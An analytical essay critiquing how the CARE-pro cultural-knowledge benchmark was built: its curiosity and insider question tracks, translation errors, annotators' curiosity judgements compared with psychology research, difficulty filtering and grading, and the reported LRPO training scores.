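The curiosity track starts from native-written questions in two existing sets, NativQA and CulturalBench, which avoids having to find writers in dozens of countries. But outsiders can only choose among questions that already came from an insider or Google.

The topics in each set depend on how it was made. Hasan and colleagues fixed NativQA's topics in advance, whereas CulturalBench's participants decided for themselves what was worth telling about their country. In a later, larger version with 1,696 questions, Chiu and colleagues limited each participant to between three and seven questions, depending on how many people they could find for the region. Food accounts for 38.9 percent of the Italian questions and religion for 23.8 percent of the Israeli ones. An annotator in China who judges the Italian questions will therefore see many about food, whether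 or not food is what makes Chinese people curious about Italy.

CARE-pro needs concise questions with one objective answer that doesn't change over time, and neither set quite has that form. CulturalBench questions come with four options, and 142 of the 1,696 have more than one correct answer. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they turned such items into open questions, or how many they took from each set.

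A machine then translates the questions and answers into English and into the annotator's mother tongue. So a question that someone in Doha typed in Arabic may reach an annotator in English and Hindi.

### The curiosity judgement

Annotators work through a spreadsheet with one question per row. In a column headed "Culturally Meaningful", they enter 1 for yes or 0 for no. The guideline lists three marks of a meaningful question:

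- It is about regional or cultural knowledge of the place, such as daily habits, local words, norms or traditions.
- It feels "interesting or worth learning" from the annotator's own cultural perspective.
- It is specific, not broad or open-ended.

Annotators who are unsure have to answer no. They also have to set aside sensitive topics and matters of opinion.

The guideline illustrates the judgement with three questions, apparently chosen with a batch of Arabic questions in mind. "Why do Arab homes have courtyards?" gets a yes because it reflects architecture and lifestyle. Someone in Delhi or Bogotá who has seen such a house in a film might well wonder about it, and the answer involves climate, privacy and family life.

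"What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" fails the test for foreign curiosity because it asks for a generic fact. Being about an Arab country isn't enough for a question to pass. A pupil in Madrid may need the answer for a geography test, but learns nothing from it about how Saudis live.

"Who won the 2022 World Cup?" is marked "no" because it isn't culturally unique. Football fans in nearly every country have asked it. The question could easily appear among searches from Doha because Qatar hosted the tournament, but the winner was Argentina.

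The courtyard question is offered as a model, but it doesn't fit the demand for a single objective answer well. Arab homes have courtyards for several reasons, including shade, air and privacy, and people may disagree about which matters most. A reply that mentions only privacy might be right or wrong depending on how the reference answer is worded.

The instructions for grading replies include some questions in Chinese that look like products of the curiosity track, though Guo and colleagues don't label them as such. One is whether Oman allows people to drink alcohol in public, and the reference answer is that the law forbids both drinking and being drunk in public. Another is how India celebrates August 15, its independence day (with flag-raising ceremonies, parades and cultural events). A third is how the groom usually arrives at an Indian wedding (on horseback, with the wedding procession).

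The question about Oman resembles the repaired version of the American alcohol question, and a Chinese tourist has a good reason to ask it. The wedding question shares a weakness with similar natively written questions, because customs differ between Indian communities and the reference answer presents one custom as the usual one.

### Rewriting the translation

If the annotator answers yes, they next check the machine translation into their own language. They rewrite the question and answer if the text is awkward or wrong in meaning. The result should sound natural to a native speaker and preserve the facts and cultural meaning of the English version.

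This step can catch many of the errors that spoil machine-translated benchmarks. For example, a Spanish speaker comparing the two texts would immediately notice if the country Turkey had been translated as the bird.

Annotators check each translation against the English version, which for an Arabic question is itself a machine translation. Most Hindi speakers can't read the Arabic original, so they can't tell whether the English has changed its meaning. The spreadsheet has columns for a rewritten question and answer in the annotator's language, but none for a corrected English text.

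The published data, available on Hugging Face as *care pro* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026), include such errors. In the insider track, one Chinese question asks whether there are shared bicycles on the roads of Dalian, a port city in northeastern China, but "the roads of Dalian" is translated into English as "Dalian Road". Another asks where to find a large football-shaped structure that people call the symbol of Dalian, and the structure becomes a football stadium in English. Only the English is wrong in these cases, because the Chinese text is the original. In the curiosity track, an error of this kind would be in the version that the annotator treats as correct.

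### Google and a language model

The annotator then searches Google with the English question and again with the version in their own language. A search counts as good if the top five results contain a correct or mostly correct answer, and as bad if the results are wrong, irrelevant or incomplete, or if there are none.

Next, the annotator gives both versions to one language model of their choice, such as GPT-5, Gemini, Claude, Qwen or Llama, and labels each reply good or bad in the same way. Two annotators may choose models of very different strength, so an item that looks easy to one could look hard to the other.

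Every question that passes the curiosity judgement therefore gets four labels. Guo and colleagues use these to filter by difficulty, removing questions that search engines or language models can readily answer. A question can pass the curiosity judgement and still be removed by this filter. For example, an annotator should find the courtyard question meaningful, but a current model would probably explain Arab courtyards well in both English and Hindi, so the question could be removed as too easy.

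Because NativQA's questions and answers came from Google, someone who repeats the search in Arabic should have a good chance of finding the answer. The annotator searches in English and Hindi instead, so an item may count as hard only because nobody has written about the subject in those languages. Testing whether the answer can be found in those languages is reasonable if the person asking reads no Arabic.

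Annotators also need to know the right answer to label a search result, and they usually won't know it when the question is about a foreign country. They presumably compare the result with the reference answer, although the guideline doesn't mention this. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct search result will look wrong, and the question may be kept as a difficult one.

Finally, a second annotator validates each item for quality and consistency. Guo and colleagues don't say whether this annotator repeats the curiosity judgement or only checks the wording and the answer.

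### Questions that only a local would think of

In the insider track, by contrast, annotators write about a place they know. They draw ideas from memory and from sites such as Reddit and the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Rednote, using search phrases like "Only locals in XX know". The guideline suggests 15 areas, from dialect and street food to lucky numbers and pets. Annotators write each question and answer in their own language and in English, search Google in both languages, and try the question on one language model in either language.

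One of the results is the question about the small white room at Peking University. Only someone who already knows the room exists could ask it. A student in Bogotá who has never seen the campus couldn't wonder about it, and would have little use for the answer. The question is a good test of how deeply a model knows Beijing, but it is the kind a quiz host asks to test knowledge, unlike the courtyard question, which someone would ask to learn the answer.

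The tracks overlap in practice, and several insider items would suit a curious foreigner well. In Medellín, *buñuelo*, the name of a fried cheese ball, also means a novice driver. When a host in Shanghai remarks that everyone has eaten well, "chi hao le", it can be a polite hint that the guests should leave. The guideline encourages this overlap by telling annotators to think of things that outsiders often misunderstand or ask about. An item's label records how the team collected it, so a foreigner might also ask a question labeled as insider.

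The insider items also show that annotators followed their instructions loosely. Under the guideline, only local residents should typically know the answer. Yet the set includes questions about which Colombian writer won the Nobel Prize for Literature and how high Bogotá lies above sea level, and both answers (Gabriel García Márquez and 2,640 meters) are easy to find online. Answers should also be timeless and free of opinion, but there are questions about the best high school in Dalian, the cheapest shopping in Noida (a city next to Delhi) and the price of a bus ride with a Dalian travel card, 0.95 yuan. These examples don't prove that the curiosity track has similar lapses, but they are a reason not to assume that every item in the data follows the written rules.

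### What is in the set

Hindi accounts for 487 of CARE-pro's questions (63 percent), Chinese for 204 (26 percent) and Spanish for 84 (11 percent). Guo and colleagues don't report how each language's questions are split between the tracks, but at least 174 of the 462 curiosity questions must be in Hindi, because Chinese and Spanish together have only 288 questions. The true number is probably higher, since many of the Chinese and Spanish questions are insider items.

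The number of countries is less clear. The published data use 46 region labels, which mix cities, provinces and whole countries. At least 16 of them, such as Shanghai, Noida and Cali, appear on insider items. That leaves about 30 for the foreign places in the curiosity track, fewer than the 45 countries and regions in CulturalBench alone. Curation may have removed every question about some places, or the team may never have shown those questions to annotators.

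The annotators were university students who took part voluntarily, and the acknowledgements thank eight people for help with annotation. The set thus draws on the knowledge and interests of a few people. For example, all the Spanish insider questions in the published preview are about Colombia.

### Must a question be both regional and interesting?

The guideline is ambiguous about the most important decision in the curiosity track, which is whether a question must both reflect regional knowledge and spark curiosity. In its opening, a meaningful question does one *or* the other. The definition further down lists regional content and interest as separate points without stating whether a question needs both. Guo and colleagues write in the paper that they removed questions that did not arouse curiosity, which makes interest a requirement.

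Whether a question must be marked as both local and interesting, or only one of the two, matters for questions that are plainly local but don't interest the annotator. Suppose a Hindi speaker recognizes the CulturalBench question about exasperated Singaporeans as local knowledge but has no wish to learn the answer. The question is kept if either mark is enough and dropped if it needs both.

The three examples clear up only part of the confusion. Interest alone is not enough, despite the "or" in the opening, because many people would find the World Cup question interesting, yet it gets a no for not being culturally unique. But the examples don't show whether regional content alone is enough, since none of them is a cultural question that an annotator finds dull. The reasons given for the three decisions concern architecture, generic facts and cultural uniqueness, and none mentions whether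 anyone wants to know the answer.

Guo and colleagues probably intended that a question should both be about culture and make foreigners curious, since they describe the filter in terms of curiosity in the main text and the appendix. An annotator who learned the task from the examples could still have judged only whether a question was about culture. In that case, some of the 462 questions were chosen for their subject matter alone.

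### How hard does a question have to be?

The difficulty filter has a similar gap. Four labels that can each be good or bad give 16 possible patterns, and the guideline for the curiosity track doesn't state which of them remove a question. Several rules would be sensible:

| An item stays if ... | Patterns that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| at least one of the four results is bad | 15 |
| neither Google nor the model is good in both languages | 9 |
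| Google and the model are both bad in the annotator's language | 4 |
| all four results are bad | 1 |

Suppose Google answers the courtyard question in English but not in Hindi, while the model answers it in both. The most lenient rule would keep the question, and the other three would remove it. The patterns aren't equally common, so the counts don't measure what share of real questions each rule would keep, but the strictest rule would produce a much harder test than the most lenient one.

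The insider guideline has a rule close to the lenient one, requiring an unsatisfactory result from Google or a language model in at least one language. Perhaps the team applied it to both tracks. A sentence in the main text suggests a stricter rule. It excludes questions that language models "or" search engines can readily answer, which might mean that one success is enough for removal. But that sentence also covers the insider track, where it conflicts with the guideline, so it is weak evidence about the curiosity track.

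The public release doesn't resolve either ambiguity. Each item in *care pro* has a question, an answer, English versions of both where they exist, a language, a region and a label for the track. The release omits the curiosity judgements, the good and bad labels, the names of the models that annotators chose, the set each question came from and all the rejected questions. Some insider items, such as those about Nanjing and Putian, have no English text, although the guideline called for it and an English search would have needed it.

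The code is also public, under the title *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Preference Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026). Its introductory page explains the two tracks and how to grade a model's replies, but gives no rule for choosing questions. The annotators' spreadsheets had columns for the judgement, the four results and the name of the model. If the spreadsheets still exist, they would show which patterns of results led to removal and how many questions were removed at each step. They would not show whether an annotator who entered 1 was curious or had only recognized a cultural topic, because the same column recorded both.

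## Does a yes-or-no judgement measure real curiosity?

Psychologists often define curiosity as a wish for missing knowledge. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes it as the deprivation people feel when they notice a gap in what they know or understand. On this "information-gap" account, Spaniards who have seen Arab houses in films, and notice that they can't explain the courtyards, feel deprived until they find out. Loewenstein adds that curiosity is intense but passes quickly, and that finding the answer tends to disappoint.

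If this is right, researchers can measure curiosity only in people who have noticed a gap in their knowledge and have not yet learned the answer.

### Paying for answers

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested the account with 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology lay in a brain scanner, read each question and silently guessed the answer. They rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100 percent before seeing the answer.

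Curiosity was highest when the students were about half sure. Kang and colleagues fitted this equation, in which *P* is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and curiosity is in standard deviations above or below a student's own average:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*)

The value is −0.49 for a student with no idea of the answer (*P* = 0), +0.51 for one who is half sure, and −0.88 for one who is certain.

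People can easily say they are curious, so Kang and colleagues also tested whether students would give something up to see the answers. Ten students got 25 tokens for 50 questions and had to spend one token to see an answer, so seeing one answer meant going without another. Another 20 students had to wait a random 5 to 25 seconds for each answer, and could skip to the next question at any time without seeing it. In both versions, students were more likely to spend a token or wait when they had rated their curiosity higher, and the link was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 students individually. Students waited an average of 3.7 seconds longer for each increase of one standard deviation in curiosity.

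Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, repeated the waiting test online with 41 people in Germany, using 20 of the same questions. Curiosity again peaked at about 50 percent confidence, and an increase of one standard deviation in curiosity roughly tripled the odds that someone would wait.

These experiments used a seven-point scale, but a yes or no can also predict behavior. In an experiment in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, people said whether they were curious about each item, and said yes to 59 percent. They could then reveal the answer one letter at a time as a hint. They revealed an average of 3.3 letters when they had said yes and 2.0 when they had said no. So the yes-or-no format is not the main weakness of the CARE-pro judgement.

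### Knowing too little to be curious

Many studies have found that people are most curious about things they partly know. In *The Curious U*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) review seven theories that predict or imply this pattern. They also remark that people are unlikely to be curious about a fact completely unconnected to what they already know.

Any test of foreign curiosity will tend to keep questions about things that foreigners half know, such as Indian weddings and Arab courtyards, and drop questions about places they know nothing about, even though they have the most to learn there. A Chinese student who has watched a few Indian films may well wonder how the groom arrives at a wedding. The same student has probably never heard of a zemstvo, so they would not notice a particular gap in their knowledge when a question mentions the first congress of Tver zemstvo doctors.

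Ignorance doesn't always prevent curiosity, however. One of the theories in the review by Ten and colleagues comes from Dubey and Griffiths, who suppose that people try to maximize the value of what they know:

V = Σ *pᵢcᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance of meeting question *i* again and *cᵢ* is a person's confidence of answering it correctly. If seeing the answer makes someone certain of it, their confidence rises from *c* to 1 and V rises by *p*(1 − *c*). If all questions are equally likely to come up again, the answers people know least add the most to V. But if people mostly meet things they already know something about, so that *p* is proportional to *c*, the gain is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*). This gain is largest when *c* is one half, which gives the same hump as in the students' ratings.

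Dubey and Griffiths tested this by telling people how the questions would be chosen for a later quiz with small rewards. As Spitzer and colleagues recount, people who expected a random selection were most willing to wait for the answers they knew least. People who expected to see more of the questions they had felt confident about preferred to wait for answers they half knew.

A person in Bogotá with no travel plans will rarely come across facts about Oman, and most of those will concern things that already reach Colombia through films and news. But someone who starts a job in Muscat next month may want to know the law on public drinking even with no background knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked people how important each answer was to them. Curiosity about unimportant answers peaked at medium confidence, while curiosity about important ones was high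 at low and medium confidence and fell only as people became surer.

In one study, importance alone predicted curiosity better than confidence did. The same people rated importance and curiosity in one sitting, so a general liking for a question may have raised both ratings. Still, an annotator's personal plans could easily decide whether they say yes to a question about Oman.

The way a question is presented also affects whether people say they are curious about it. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026), Frede, Bardach and colleagues gave about 1,000 people a test on elephant conservation in Botswana, then let them read or skip six short chapters on it. Half of the participants first saw a message such as "Your knowledge is at 33%" for each chapter. Among people with a moderate gap (33 or 67 percent), those who saw the message were more likely to read. Someone who sees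 a question about Botswana in a spreadsheet, with no context, may therefore say no when they would have said yes after reading two sentences about the country.

### What a yes in the spreadsheet can mean

The CARE-pro guideline accepts questions that feel "interesting or worth learning", but a question can be one without the other. A student in Mexico City may consider Oman's alcohol law well worth learning, out of respect or for safety, but have no interest in reading about it. The same student may be very curious about whether the groom's horse ever bolts at an Indian wedding, though hardly anyone would call that worth learning.

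Spitzer and colleagues' second experiment shows that how important people find a question can differ from how curious they are about it. They asked 38 people about the Covid pandemic instead of trivia, and ratings of importance and confidence predicted who would wait for an answer better than ratings of curiosity did. If the annotators mostly marked questions they thought important, they may still have picked ones that some people would look up, but out of duty or need rather than curiosity.

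The annotators could probably also see the answers while they judged the questions. They had to correct the translated answer as well as the question, so the spreadsheet must have contained it, and the guideline has no instruction to cover it. By Loewenstein's account, anyone who has already read that the groom comes on horseback no longer has a gap in their knowledge to be curious about. They can only guess whether they would have wondered, or decide whether the answer was interesting. Kang and colleagues avoided this by collecting every rating before they showed the answer.

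Translation can push the judgement towards yes or no. In Singapore, leaving a packet of tissues on a table to reserve it is called "choping". A machine might leave the word as it is, which makes the custom sound mysterious, or translate it as "reserving", which makes it sound like something people do everywhere. Annotators repair a translation only after answering yes, so nobody fixes a question that a bad translation has made dull or baffling. The English version shown beside the question gives some protection if it is the better translation.

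The instruction to answer no when in doubt makes the remaining questions more reliable. But people are most often in doubt about places they know little about, so the rule probably strengthens the preference for partly familiar ones. This may be one reason the published curiosity questions seem to cover only about 30 foreign places.

The few students who judged the questions for Guo and colleagues stand in for whole foreign audiences. The team that recruited them is partly based at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, so some of the students may be living abroad. A Hindi speaker who shares a laboratory with Chinese and Colombian colleagues has probably learned enough about their countries to be curious about both, and may not be typical of people in Bihar.

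### Would a second annotator agree?

Guo and colleagues report agreement figures for the language models that sorted their training questions by topic and graded replies. They report none for the curiosity judgement, and they don't say what share of the questions the annotators rejected. Readers need both numbers to assess how reliable the judgement is, because annotators who reject few questions can agree often by chance.

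Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 translated questions:

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: yes** | 79 | 10 | 89 |
| **Annotator A: no** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **Total** | 89 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions. But each says yes to 89 percent, so even if they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes to 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2 percent and both say no to 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2 percent. That makes 80.4 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

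kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.800 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These two annotators agree on 80 percent of the questions, but knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If they had both said yes to 40 questions, both said no to 40 and disagreed on 20, they would still agree on 80 percent, but chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.60.

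The share of questions the annotators rejected also matters. If they kept 95 percent, the 462 curiosity questions are nearly the same as a sample filtered only for difficulty, but if they kept 10 percent, the set depends heavily on what a few students happened to like.

A low kappa could reflect differences in taste rather than carelessness. One Hindi speaker may love food and another architecture, so they could disagree while both answering honestly. To tell taste from carelessness, a researcher could give the same annotators the same questions again a few weeks later. People with stable tastes would mostly repeat their answers, but even a careful annotator would change some because curiosity passes quickly.

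### Why a rough filter can still help

Judging whether a question makes you curious takes far less time than writing a new one. In *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, people took under three seconds to decide whether they were curious. At that speed, one person could judge 1,000 questions in about 46 minutes, though reading a translation beside its English version would take longer.

Even an unreliable judgement can improve a set of questions. Suppose 40 percent of the translated questions would interest a foreign audience, and annotators say yes to 80 percent of those and to 30 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, keeping those marked yes leaves 320 interesting ones and 180 others. The share of interesting questions rises from 40 to 64 percent.

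The filter is also probably better at rejecting questions than at finding the most interesting ones. Even annotators with different tastes are likely to agree that an outsider would never ask about a particular district office's opening date. But the filter can't add questions that the source sets lack.

### Could a model play the foreigner?

A developer might save more money by asking a language model to judge the questions "as a person from Mexico". *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) provides some evidence on how well such personas imitate people's curiosity. Its evaluation method, CUEST, compares models with 4,455 questions from 18 countries on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer website.

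Borah and colleagues ranked 16 topics, such as pets, politics and family, by how many questions each country's users had asked about them. They then told six models to represent each country and rank the same topics by curiosity. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were in reverse order. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, had the highest correlation, 0.17, and GPT-4o had the lowest, −0.29. The other four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, fell between −0.09 and −0.22.

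The human rankings may partly explain these poor results. Vietnam and Thailand have only 52 questions each, or about three per topic, so one or two more questions could move a topic several places. For India and Australia, the published list of people's favorite topics begins in alphabetical order, with arts and humanities, beauty and style, business and finance, and cars and transportation. This suggests that these topics had equal counts and that a program listed them by name. If so, no persona could have matched the rankings well.

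A better reason for caution is that the human and model questions were about different things. Borah and colleagues noticed that people often asked about other countries. Someone in Britain wondered how the world would differ if Britain had won the War of 1812, and someone in Brazil asked whom others would support in a war between the United States and Russia. Llama 3 8B mostly generated bland questions about its assigned country, such as how French couples celebrate their first anniversary. The prompt probably encouraged this by telling the model to base its questions on its own cultural context. Still, a persona that produces questions about its own country by default is a poor substitute for an annotator whose whole task is to look beyond their own culture.

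The personas also varied less from country to country than people did. On measures of style such as ambiguity, the standard deviation was 0.079 for people and 0.029 for models. Some of that difference comes from chance variation in the small human samples. Still, if a model gives its Mexican and Indian personas much the same interests, it can't show which questions interest Mexicans in particular. Running it twice might produce an excellent kappa, but that would only show that its judgements are consistent.

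CUEST does not show how well a persona would judge questions about foreign cultures, because its topic rankings count everything people asked. A Filipino's question about a sick dog counts toward pets, whether or not that person is curious about Finland. Even if a persona's topic rankings matched real people's perfectly, they would not help a developer choose between two questions about Finnish food. Personas might do better at that narrower task, but finding out would require comparing their answers with those of real Filipinos.

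### Other ways to find out what foreigners want to know

One alternative is to have people write their own questions. For *TyDi QA* (2020), a benchmark in 11 languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues showed writers the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions that they wanted answered and that the text didn't answer. The questions could be about a different subject, so a prompt about apples might lead someone to ask about Steve Jobs.

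This method fits the information-gap account well, because question writers learn a little from the opening of an article and can then notice what is missing. If Hindi speakers saw the openings of articles about Oman, they could ask things that no Omani had thought to write down. But someone then has to find the answers, and many TyDi QA questions had no answer in the article that annotators searched. The writers were also told to produce questions, so some of their questions may reflect the task more than curiosity.

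Wikipedia page views cover far more people. Hupkes and Bogoychev used them to find topics of local interest for MultiLoKo, and a developer could also look for articles about India that many people read in Spanish. That would identify popular subjects without anyone having to rate them. But a view of the article on Indian weddings doesn't show what the reader wanted to know, and a new film or a celebrity's wedding can multiply the views for a week. The Spanish edition's readers also include people from Spain, Mexico and Colombia, as well as Indians who read Spanish, and the view counts combine them.

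Unlike page views, search logs record what people typed, and a search company can usually tell roughly where they were. A log of Hindi searches from India about Oman would be strong evidence of what people there want to know and how often they ask each question. It would probably include many searches about visas, wages and flights, which CARE-pro's emphasis on customs and traditions might exclude. Search companies rarely publish such logs, partly for privacy. Searching also requires some background, since people can only look up a custom if they know it exists or can describe it.

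On some forums, such as Reddit's AskAnAmerican, people put questions directly to foreigners. These questions come closest to what the curiosity track is meant to represent, because an outsider chose to ask an insider, often explained why, and got replies from people who live in the country. However, the askers are self-selected, and on the large English-language forums they have to write in English. Many of their questions also invite an argument. One Filipino on Yahoo! Answers asked why people in nearly every country dislike Americans, which is about foreigners but has no short, objective answer.

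The most direct check on the CARE-pro judgement would be to collect graded ratings from many people. They would see each question in their own language without the answer, and rate their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The confidence ratings would show whether a question failed because people already knew the answer or because they had too little background to care. Requiring people to give something up, such as time, to see the answer would help separate wanting to know from approving of the subject. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, for example, participants in a lottery experiment answered yes or no to "Do you want to see the outcome?" and had to wait if they said yes.

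Each question needs many raters because a single annotator can only put the share of interested people at 0 or 100 percent. With 50 people drawn at random from the audience, the standard error of that share is at most 7 percentage points. At ten seconds per rating, collecting 50 ratings for each of the 462 curiosity questions would take about 64 hours of work in total. The ratings would cover only questions that someone else had written, so they would complement data on the questions people ask for themselves on forums and in searches.

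## What does a score on the curated questions mean?

After annotators choose the questions that make them curious, CARE-pro's difficulty filter removes those that Google or a language model already answers well. The remaining questions are ones that some system has failed, so a model can score badly on them and still answer most of what a foreign audience asks.

Suppose Hindi speakers are curious about 100 questions on Oman. Researchers try the questions on one language model, the filter model, which answers 80 of them well. They remove those 80 and publish the other 20 as a benchmark. Model A can answer 85 of the original 100, including all 80 removed questions, so it answers 5 of the 20 published questions and scores 25 percent.

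This equation connects the two figures:

accuracy on all questions = 0.8 × accuracy on removed questions + 0.2 × accuracy on kept questions

For model A, that is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Getting from 25 percent back to 85 requires knowing what share of the questions the filter removed and how well the model does on them. Guo and colleagues publish neither figure for CARE-pro. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes the same problem with filters that drop questions a model may have seen in training, since the remaining questions may not represent the original set.

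The removed questions may well be the ones people ask most. If many foreigners wonder about a custom, someone has probably written an article about it, and Google and the models can then explain it. The Brazilian student bound for Ohio, for example, wants to know the legal drinking age there. Any current model can answer that, so the filter would remove the question, and the benchmark would give no credit for an answer many students need.

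### Hard for which model?

Model B also answers 85 of the 100 questions about Oman correctly, but 70 of those are removed questions and 15 are kept ones. It scores 75 percent on the benchmark, three times model A's score, although the two models are equally useful to the Hindi speakers. Model A scores lower only because its mistakes are more like the filter model's.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four English test sets. They used each model in turn as the filter. The model converted every question into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the training data, predicted the answers from those numbers. An algorithm removed the questions that enough classifiers got right and repeated the process until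 few were left to remove. Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

Filtering with stronger models generally left harder questions. In one of the sets, MNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full set, but none scored above 45 percent after one of the strongest models filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. All but the weakest models fell several places on the sets they had filtered themselves.

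Chance probably explains some of the reshuffling. After the strictest filtering of MNLI, all the models scored between about 35 and 45 percent, so a few answers could move a model several places. The models were also far weaker than today's, so the effect may not be the same size on CARE-pro.

Making a filter stricter does not always change how models rank. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a test of social bias that keeps only questions above a threshold. Raising the threshold changed the scores but barely changed the order of the models. That experiment varied the filter's strictness, though, while Phang and colleagues varied which model did the filtering.

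Each CARE-pro annotator chose their own model, which may spread the disadvantage over several models. The published data don't name those models, so a developer can't tell whether its own was among them.

The filter also goes out of date. A question that a model failed in 2025 may be easy for one released in late 2026, or a Hindi website may now explain the subject. Scores on the 20 questions about Oman would then rise, and the benchmark would no longer consist of questions that current systems fail. It still wouldn't represent what Hindi speakers want to know about Oman, because the 80 easier questions would be missing.

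### Wrong reference answers pass the filter

Suppose three of the 100 reference answers about Oman are wrong. If the filter model answers those three questions correctly, its answers won't match the reference answers, so the researchers will count the questions as difficult and keep them. If they keep 20 questions in total, the share of faulty items rises from 3 percent in the original set to 15 percent in the benchmark.

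Something similar seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions closely reviewed from the test had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after another team checked and repaired the test, eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version.

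Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filter models kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those questions may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or labeled with the wrong answer. CARE-pro's second annotator should catch some of the faulty questions, but even a perfect model might score well below 100 percent on the questions that remain.

### How CARE-pro grades a reply

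OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b grades the replies. It compares each one with the reference answer and labels it correct, correct but in the wrong language, incorrect, or not attempted. Guo and colleagues adapted this procedure from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions.

Only answers labeled "correct" earn credit, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question counts as wrong. This is reasonable if the person asking reads only Hindi. But a low score can mean that a model gets the facts wrong or that it switches to English, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

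The instructions allow a model to hedge or guess if its reply contains all the important information in the reference answer and nothing false. A model that names only Malia when asked for the names of Barack Obama's children gets "incorrect". For the question about how the groom arrives at an Indian wedding, the reference answer is "on horseback". Under the same instructions, a reply that this depends on family tradition, with no definite answer, gets "not attempted", although it is arguably more accurate than the reference answer.

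The grader agreed with human annotators on 93.5 percent of replies. At that rate, it would label about 32 of the 487 Hindi replies differently from a person. Some of those differences wouldn't affect the score, such as when a person chose "incorrect" and the grader chose "not attempted". But when a model gets only a handful of questions right, a few grading errors can change its score a lot.

The grading method can affect which model ranks higher. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a benchmark of facts about India in 20 languages, grades replies with a language model and with two kinds of text matching. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini swap places when the grading method changes.

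### What three small models scored

Guo and colleagues built CARE-pro to test language-routed policy optimization (LRPO), a training method in which a model answers each training question in several languages. A program scores each reply by its similarity to a good reference reply, corrects for some language pairs tending to get higher similarity scores, and gives zero to replies in the wrong language. Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. A component called the router learns which languages work best for each topic and region. One training question, in Japanese, was which city has Ferragamo's flagship store. The model answered Rome in Japanese and English, but correctly answered Florence in French.

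The main comparison is with GRPO, a standard method in which the model practises only in the language of the question. These are the CARE-pro scores, in percent, for three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google:

| Model | Training | Chinese and Spanish | Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | none added | 3.50 | 2.26 | 3.09 |
| | GRPO | 2.91 | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| | LRPO | 3.96 | 3.08 | 3.66 |
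| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none added | 8.58 | 0.82 | 5.99 |
| | GRPO | 8.26 | 0.82 | 5.78 |
| | LRPO | 12.36 | 1.23 | 8.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | none added | 16.74 | 12.94 | 15.47 |
| | GRPO | 19.75 | 17.25 | 18.92 |
| | LRPO | 19.26 | 16.84 | 18.45 |

Guo and colleagues also tried four other training methods. LRPO had the highest CARE-pro average only with Qwen. With Gemma it scored just below GRPO, and with Llama two of the other methods scored higher.

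Hindi is in a separate column because the added training included Chinese and Spanish but not Hindi. Qwen's Hindi score rose by half, from 0.82 to 1.23 percent, but this is a rise from four correct answers to six out of 487. The standard error of the lower score is about 0.4 points, as large as the rise. Gemma's improvement in Hindi is larger, from 63 correct answers to 82, but GRPO raised it to 84 without any practice in other languages.

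The averages give each language equal weight, but CARE-pro has far fewer Spanish questions than Hindi ones, so each Spanish question counts nearly six times as much. One more correct answer raises a model's average by 0.40 points in Spanish and 0.07 points in Hindi. Qwen's average rose by 2.66 points with LRPO, and Hindi contributed only 0.14 of that. About seven more correct Spanish answers alone would have produced the whole rise.

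Qwen's gain also depended on a warm-up stage, in which the model learned from 420 sample prompts to reply in whatever language it was told to use. The warm-up alone raised its average from 5.99 to 6.92, while LRPO without the warm-up raised it only to 6.01. Because correct answers in the wrong language get no credit on CARE-pro, some of the gain may have come from replying in the right language more often rather than from more accurate information about the places in the questions.

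Guo and colleagues tested whether LRPO's advantage over GRPO could be due to chance. They redrew the set of languages at random 20,000 times and found a significant advantage in the overall average for Qwen (p = 0.021) and Gemma (p = 0.046), but not for Llama. The overall average covers five benchmarks, one of which has 44 languages. CARE-pro has only three languages, so the test is little help in judging the CARE-pro results.

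The scores also don't show how well any model answers the questions foreigners are curious about, because Guo and colleagues don't score the insider and curiosity tracks separately. If every question counted equally, a model that correctly answered 5 percent of the insider questions and 25 percent of the curiosity questions would get the same overall score, 17 percent, as a model that correctly answered 17 percent of each.

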